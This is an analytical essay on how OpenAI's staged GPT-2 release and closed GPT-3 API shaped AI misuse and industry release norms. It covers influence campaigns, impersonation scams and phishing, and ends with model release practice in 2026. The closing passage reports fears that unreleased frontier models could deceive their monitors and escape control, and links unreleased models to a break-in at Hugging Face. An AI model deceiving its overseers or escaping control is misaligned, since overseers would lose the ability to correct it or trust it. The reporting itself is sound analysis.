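| "Trolling Stone", run from several countries | February | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles in regional news | Low 4 |
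| "No Bell", probably Russian | February | Articles in African media by an invented academic | 53 articles; about 3,000 followers for one Facebook page | Low 4 |
| "Fish Food", probably Russian | February | Posts for accounts on X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute, run by Russian accounts | August | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
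| "Dark Clark", Russian | October | A false think tank, forged recordings and hoaxes in Latin America | Official denials and a politician's response | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iranian | October | Articles by invented journalists | Almost 100 articles, often with few reactions | 4 |

These examples are unusually successful. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above category 1 or 2. He also describes the October pair as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, although OpenAI had already placed two campaigns in category 4 in February.

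The "Fish Food" campaign comes close to an experiment on whether the writing matters. One of its operators generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the text. The sample is small, but the result fits the rest of the table, where the highest-rated campaigns got their stories into news outlets.

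A high rating also doesn't mean that AI was responsible for an operation's success. The "Dark Clark" operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and NPR notes that fakes made with AI were a minority of their work. The supposed Burke Institute used ChatGPT to write its promotional posts, but when OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on its website, it found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

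"Trolling Stone" was the kind of astroturfing Eric Zelikman had predicted in 2019, and its instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. Its operators mostly ended up commenting on articles they had produced themselves. People were also automating the rest of the work, something OpenAI had not seen anyone attempt with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of fake American and Chinese immigrant personas whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

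Russia had run a much larger campaign without language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that during the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. The campaign reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, though researchers still disagree about its effect. DCWeekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week in the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. Getting an audience is still hard even though text has become easy to produce.

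However, OpenAI can rate only the campaigns it finds. Its reports would not include comments that pass for those of ordinary people, the kind Zelikman feared most. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that it catches abusers before they achieve much.

### Impersonation

OpenAI listed impersonation as a possible misuse in 2019 without testing it, but this prediction has held up well. In February 2026, OpenAI described a network, probably in Cambodia, that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as at least six invented law firms, as real lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They promised to recover the victims' money and demanded fees in advance.

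The scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate their messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also used it to generate fake bar association membership cards. Their messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The FBI and at least one of the real law firms issued public warnings about the scheme.

A second network, also probably Cambodian, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers then took over with ChatGPT's help. The operators' own figures suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. One of the accounts behind the scheme belonged to an API customer, the kind of user OpenAI had vetted individually in 2020.

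Romance fraud is much older than AI, and nobody has measured how much AI increased these networks' earnings. It most likely helped them work across languages, since the dating scheme had Chinese-speaking supervisors, Indonesian-speaking staff and Indonesian victims.

States have also impersonated officials, though AI's role in this is less obvious. The "Dark Clark" operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The operators also took credit for some events they had not caused, so their claims need such outside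 confirmation.

### Spam and phishing

In 2019, OpenAI mainly worried about cheap messages sent in bulk, of which only a few need to succeed. Recent research focuses more on spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested machine-written messages with four levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. People found the most personal messages more convincing than the least personal ones and were more likely to say they would click. Wrong, vague or inappropriate details made them suspicious.

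The experiment has two limits. All the messages that mentioned a colleague were in the most personal group, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the colleague's name from that of the other details. They also asked people what they would do instead of measuring whether they clicked. Because real attacks on unsuspecting people raise ethical problems, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used a similar design, in which one group rated three machine-written phishing emails and another rated three real ones from an industry database.

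Evidence from actual attackers suggests a modest change. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that drafted phishing emails in several languages and adapted the style to local habits. OpenAI judged that the users were mainly saving time on work they already did, and found no sign that its models had given them abilities beyond well-documented public techniques. Saving time can still increase harm if it lets attackers send more messages, and OpenAI does not say how many people these accounts deceived.

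Writing personal messages also requires a model that follows instructions and gets facts right, and GPT-2 did both badly. OpenAI was right that language models would help with phishing, but GPT-2 would have been a poor tool for the kind that now looks most effective.

### What can be seen of hosted and downloaded models

Nearly all of this evidence about banned accounts comes from one company, OpenAI, which can read what its customers type. The "Dark Clark" operators discussed wages and hiring decisions in their prompts, which helped OpenAI conclude that they controlled the false think tank rather than worked for it. If a provider looks for a kind of misuse and finds none, that is some evidence that the misuse is rare on its service.

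Providers still miss some misuse. If DCWeekly's operators were using GPT-3 or one of its successors, every article they rewrote passed through a server the provider could monitor. Yet it was the BBC and Clemson that exposed the site, and the evidence of AI came from notes its operators had forgotten to delete. More careful propagandists leave fewer clues, and some of those in OpenAI's February report had removed the dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT.

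A developer that publishes its weights has no such records, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A lack of reports about a downloaded model therefore doesn't show how much it was misused, if at all.

This makes it hard to compare the two kinds of release by counting cases of misuse. Suppose 50 campaigns use a hosted model and 50 use a downloaded one, and investigators discover 40% of the first group and 2% of the second. They will report 20 cases for the hosted model and one for the downloaded model, although the true numbers are equal.

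In October 2025, OpenAI got a rare view of misuse that usually stays hidden. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI knew of the campaign only because of this use of ChatGPT. Other reports from the user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI found matching posts online, but they did not appear to come from its models.

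OpenAI and researchers at Georgetown and Stanford had predicted this in a 2023 report. Even if the best models stayed behind APIs, they wrote, "propagandists will likely gravitate towards open-source alternatives" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*). Anima Anandkumar had warned in 2019 that governments could rebuild a withheld model, but by 2025 they could download a model instead.

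The case is more favourable to OpenAI's choice of an API for GPT-3, because the company could refuse the request and later ban the account. But the refusal did not prevent the campaign, which had little effect. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art website Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, social networks removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and they did not need to know which model had written the posts.

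## Did these decisions lead other developers to keep their weights closed?

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their strongest models only through apps and APIs, while DeepSeek and others let anyone download theirs. Many people trace the closed models back to GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives the usual sequence, in which OpenAI published GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages, and kept its weights closed from GPT-3 onwards, as did much of the industry. This sequence doesn't establish that OpenAI's decisions led others to keep their weights closed. They did so only if other developers would probably have published their best weights had OpenAI published GPT-3, or released GPT-2 in full at the start.

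OpenAI's decisions probably led only a few developers to keep their weights closed. Several start-ups copied its API, which showed them how to sell access to a language model without releasing the weights. But Google was already withholding models, and the rising cost of training gave every developer a reason to protect its models. Some developers also published their weights because OpenAI had not published its own.

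### Closed models before GPT-3

Google and DeepMind had withheld some well-known models before OpenAI announced GPT-2. DeepMind published papers about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but did not release its trained networks. Volunteers later pooled their computers to build a public imitation of AlphaGo's successor.

Google's chatbot Meena is a better test, because it was a language model and Google announced it in January 2020, between OpenAI's two decisions. Google said that it would not offer a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, and that it was still considering whether to publish the trained model. It never published the model. GPT-3's API cannot have caused this, because OpenAI launched it five months after Google's announcement. The staged release of GPT-2 may have made such caution more respectable, but OpenAI had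 released the full model two months before Google announced Meena, so a company that simply followed OpenAI's example would have published Meena too.

Over the next two years, Google and DeepMind announced several larger language models, including LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM. Outsiders could not use them even through an API, so they were more closed than GPT-3. Google began offering developers an API for PaLM only in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI's success seems to have led Google to give more access to its models, though not to the weights of its best ones.

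OpenAI had also considered becoming less open long before GPT-2. Fortune reported that in the 2016 email proposing this, Ilya Sutskever explained that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Elon Musk replied "yup", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's coverage of their 2026 trial. The decisions about GPT-2 and GPT-3 may therefore have followed from an intention the founders already had.

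### A product that others could copy

Imitation is easiest to see among small companies. In 2019, AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's caution by publishing only a small version of its text generator. In August 2021 it launched Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters (three billion more than GPT-3), and offered it only through an API. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, opened its own API that November. Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. All three charged for the text that customers processed and kept the weights on machines they controlled.

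AI21 clearly had GPT-3 in mind when it chose the size of its model. OpenAI had also shown all of these companies that programmers would pay for access to a general text generator, which had not been obvious before. A start-up could now point its investors to the hundreds of applications using GPT-3.

However, these companies had good reasons to close their weights even without OpenAI's example. Chua, in *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy*, points out that Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money elsewhere, while AI is OpenAI's only business and its customers can switch to a rival at almost no cost. AI21, Cohere and Anthropic were in the same position as OpenAI.

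Publishing a model's weights seems to lower the price its developer can charge. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models cost customers 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. If the same gap had applied to GPT-3, its early price of $50 per million tokens would have fallen to between $5 and $15. The wish to avoid such a drop is enough to explain why a company would keep its weights secret, as it would any other trade secret.

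Musk had publicly condemned OpenAI for years for closing its models. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether his own AI company, xAI, had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. Commercial pressure is a likelier reason for keeping them closed than imitation of a decision he had attacked.

GPT-3 therefore seems to have most influenced how companies sold access. Without it, start-ups might have licensed their models to a few large customers or sold finished applications. It seems less likely that many of them would have published the weights of their best models.

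### The people who moved to Anthropic

The most direct connection between the two decisions and another frontier developer is through Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. So did Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights closed.

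But it does not show that the decisions changed what these people believed. The Amodeis and Clark helped make the GPT-2 decision, presumably because they already worried about publishing powerful models. They would probably have taken the same worry to Anthropic even if OpenAI had overruled them and published everything in February 2019. They did gain experience at OpenAI in running partnerships, reviewing misuse and releasing a model gradually, which would have made a cautious policy easier to carry out.

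Anthropic's first decision about Claude looked more like GPT-2's delay than GPT-3's launch. Anthropic trained an early version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It later explained that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. OpenAI had reasoned the same way in November 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with what people could already download. But Anthropic was deciding when to sell access, and it did not plan to publish the weights.

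Other people involved in the events of 2019 went on to work at organisations that shared model weights openly. Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 and then co-founded EleutherAI, which published its models. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on release strategies, went to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. Their later work suggests that experience with the GPT-2 release did not generally make people favour closed models.

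### Publication norms and structured access

OpenAI hoped its GPT-2 decision would lead the field to agree on publication norms. The Partnership on AI took up the subject after its dinner with OpenAI in March 2019, and in 2021 it issued six recommendations for publishing research responsibly. It asked researchers to describe possible harms in their papers, laboratory leaders to review risks early in a project, and conferences to consider those risks in peer review. None of the six identifies a kind of model whose weights developers should keep closed, so a company could follow them all and still publish everything. Salesforce had already done roughly that in 2019, when it consulted the Partnership about CTRL and then released the model in full.

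The idea of structured access, in which people use a model only under conditions the developer can enforce, more directly supported keeping weights closed. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane argued that the developer must prevent users from getting around its restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the system. He thought cloud services were best for this, because a user who has a copy of the software can eventually remove most of its restrictions.

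GPT-3 clearly influenced the idea, since Shevlane had studied OpenAI's two releases for his doctorate. But the paper appeared about eighteen months after the API, when AI21 and Cohere were already selling access the same way, so it cannot have caused those decisions. It may have affected later ones by giving companies and governments a safety argument for an arrangement that was also profitable. It also encouraged people to ask how much access outsiders should get. Shevlane later went to work at DeepMind.

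In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 published joint principles for deploying language models. The three companies called on developers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with the people their models affect. Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the principles. Some of the suggested controls, such as limiting how quickly customers can generate text, approving applications and monitoring unusual activity, work only if the provider runs the model. A developer that published its weights could not fully apply these controls, although the companies did not ask anyone to keep weights closed.

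Cohere, AI21 and OpenAI were already selling API access when they wrote the principles, so the principles look more like a description of their shared business than a cause of it. The principles also didn't prevent the companies from releasing weights later. Cohere and AI21 both did so for some models in 2024, and OpenAI did in 2025.

More formal rules came later, from concerns that had little to do with fake news. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and AI companies agreed that developers should publish frontier safety policies. Zhang describes these as conditional commitments, under which a developer has to add a specified safeguard if a test shows that a model has passed a certain level of dangerous ability. The developer might restrict the model to verified users at a lower level and not release it publicly at a high one. Nearly all the policies set such levels for help with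 weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks.

Some developers have policies that state beforehand what evidence would lead them to withhold a model. These policies fill a gap in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which forecast less publishing but did not say how capable a model would have to be before OpenAI withheld it. They are also close to what critics of GPT-2 wanted. It is doubtful that GPT-2 contributed much to them, because developers could have adopted them just from noticing that their models were getting better at hacking and biology.

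### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI became more secretive in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training hardware and computation, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights but had published its size, design and a good deal about its training. With GPT-4 it also withheld the kind of description that Leahy and the Brown students had used to copy GPT-2.

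OpenAI did not indicate how much each reason counted. Competition easily explains the omissions, because almost any detail about a leading model can help a rival. The safety reason is less obvious, since knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has does not help a spammer. But the details could help another laboratory build an equally capable model sooner. That laboratory might handle it less carefully, or both might take less care in order to stay ahead. Nick Bostrom had raised a similar worry in 2016. Under both reasons, the harm to avoid is a rival catching up, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart from what OpenAI withheld.

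OpenAI promised to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. That promise is consistent with a real concern about safety, but OpenAI would still choose the third parties.

Musk alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4 for commercial reasons, not for safety, as The Decoder reported. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, so the verdict does not settle the reason for the secrecy.

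There is some evidence that this kind of secrecy spread. Google disclosed in 2022 that PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but it withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. The speed of this change suggests that OpenAI's example made it easier, but the same change would be expected if both companies had just discovered how valuable chatbots were.

### Training costs and investors

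Training became far more expensive after 2019. GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 to train, which a university or a generous cloud company could cover. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, put the cost of the models behind later open releases at "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025, *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI*). A developer that spends that much usually has to raise the money from investors who expect a return.

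Some details of that pressure at OpenAI emerged from Musk's lawsuit. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Microsoft's board approved investing $2 billion in OpenAI but decided to start with $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The filing adds that Microsoft quietly invested another $2 billion in March 2021. In return, Microsoft got the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence. Later, OpenAI reportedly had to earn $100 million in revenue to secure a further $10 billion.

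Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had given in to Microsoft, so they had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging passages. But if the terms are accurate, publishing a new model's weights after March 2021 would have given away something Microsoft had paid for, so OpenAI would have needed a strong reason to do it, whatever it thought about misuse.

High costs do not always lead to closed weights, though. Meta spent heavily on models and then published them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with its 671-billion-parameter model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek put the development cost at just under $6 million, although Brooks notes that critics believe it had many more processors than it disclosed and spent much more overall. A high cost gives a company a reason to charge for its model only if it plans to earn money from the model itself.

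### The developers that published instead

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights also encouraged other developers to release theirs. In May 2022, Meta announced OPT, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meta gave that version only to researchers who applied for it but let anyone download smaller ones. In July, BigScience, which had complained that OpenAI did not design its models as objects of research, published BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. Both projects chose these sizes because they wanted to give researchers something like the model that OpenAI had kept from them, as EleutherAI had also tried to do. They would have had much less reason to build their models if OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020.

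Meta began cautiously with its next model, Llama. Björkegren writes that it announced Llama on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked them on 3 March. OpenAI had worried about this kind of leak when it shared GPT-2 with research partners. Meta at first tried to have the leaked copies removed, but on 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

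Brooks called the release of Llama a "watershed" because a large company had shown that it would spend a fortune on a capable model and then give it away. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sent Meta a critical letter about the release. Other developers nevertheless followed, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Björkegren's list of 47 major releases between late 2022 and 2025 contains 23 open-weight models and 24 closed ones. He chose the list partly to include developers that favour open weights, so it does not represent the whole industry. Still, so many major open releases would be surprising if other developers had felt bound to follow OpenAI's example.

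OpenAI's leaders did not behave as if their decisions had led other developers to keep their weights closed. In an October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026), Sam Altman wanted to release an open model as capable as GPT-3 to discourage rivals from releasing their own. He evidently expected rivals to publish such models unless OpenAI did so first. By his reasoning, keeping GPT-3 closed had made open models from other developers more likely.

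In messages from the same year that Heath reproduces, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI. Mira Murati, who led OpenAI's technical work, wrote that she wanted to bring its technology to as many developers as possible, set standards, keep the company's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar one.

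These messages are evidence of what people at OpenAI wanted and expected from such a release, but not of what it would have achieved. OpenAI did not publish the model Altman described.

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, someone asked Altman during a public question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would consider publishing some weights and research. According to Chua, who gives the whole reply, Altman said that OpenAI was discussing the idea, and that he personally thought it had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, and that it was "not our current highest priority". People often quote the "wrong side of history" remark alone, but Altman did not say that withholding GPT-2 or GPT-3 in particular had been a mistake.

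OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, its first open-weight general language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tested whether somebody could tamper with them for harmful purposes. Zhang reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for dangerous biology. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI published gpt-oss despite concluding that doing so could add to the biological capabilities already available.

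The decision resembled OpenAI's in November 2019. The company again compared its model with what people could already download, and again released it although tests had found some risk. This time the models were built for release, while OpenAI's most capable ones stayed closed.

### Release practice in 2026

In late 2026 the strongest models available to the public are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. One example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, reports that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on benchmarks. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, judged it about as good for programming tasks as the best public models from the first quarter of the year, which would put it roughly four to six months behind. Zhang cites an earlier estimate of six months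 to a year.

Ball, who works for Moonshot's competitor OpenAI, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Sutskever had predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But three years later, Ball wrote that he might be fine with open weights for a model this capable, given the level of risk it added.

The public waited about six months for an independent copy of GPT-2 and just over two years, until BLOOM, for a model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. If an open model now matches the best closed one within half a year, keeping the weights closed delays public access to similar capabilities by about half a year, even if the developer never publishes them. The developer still benefits from selling the model and controlling its use.

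*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that it has published. This view is somewhat more credible because several of the paper's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models. A developer that is unsure about a model can therefore keep both options by starting with it closed, and could work this out without OpenAI's example. But nothing obliges the developer to reconsider. OpenAI still has not published the weights of the original GPT-3 models, although it stopped offering them in January 2024, when people could already download better ones. Neither revenue from the GPT-3 models nor fear of misuse explains this very well.

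Some developers now also withhold models from API customers. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. By June it had produced a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and offered the public a version called Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Withholding a model from the API is better evidence of concern about safety than withholding its weights, because the company gives up API revenue. This evidence is not conclusive, since the company may lack the processors to serve everyone or may gain more by using the model itself.

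On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this removed the public's access to the models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

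On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is very critical of Trump, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, points out that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

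Shevlane argued that APIs would make regulation easier, and these events support his argument. The government could cut off access to Fable because Anthropic controlled the machines that held the weights, but it could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 from people who had downloaded it. According to Brooks, members of Congress asked in 2022 for export controls on the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public. When the government did use export controls in 2026, it used them on closed models, where they could work. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use the same power in secret to favour a company or a political party.

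| Case | What the developer withheld | For how long | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April 2026 | Public access | About two months, until a public version of its successor | GPT-2's delay |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | General access, at the government's request | 12 days | GPT-2's delay |
| Weights of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable | The weights, while selling access | No end announced | GPT-3's closure |
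| Stronger models inside OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | All public access | Undecided | GPT-2 in February 2019, before OpenAI had a release plan |

Developers now often delay access to a new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and then sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The public got GPT-2's full weights when the delay ended in 2019, whereas GPT-5.6 users got access only through an account.

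Models that nobody outside the developer can use are harder to compare with either decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, describes models at both companies that are far more powerful than anything they have released. People at the companies are debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees of several companies feared that executives would put profit first.

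The concern here differs from the one in February 2019, when OpenAI also held back a model without a release date. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of what other people might do with it, and the model could do nothing while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. The employees who spoke to Axios worry that the models themselves will deceive the people monitoring them and escape their control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.
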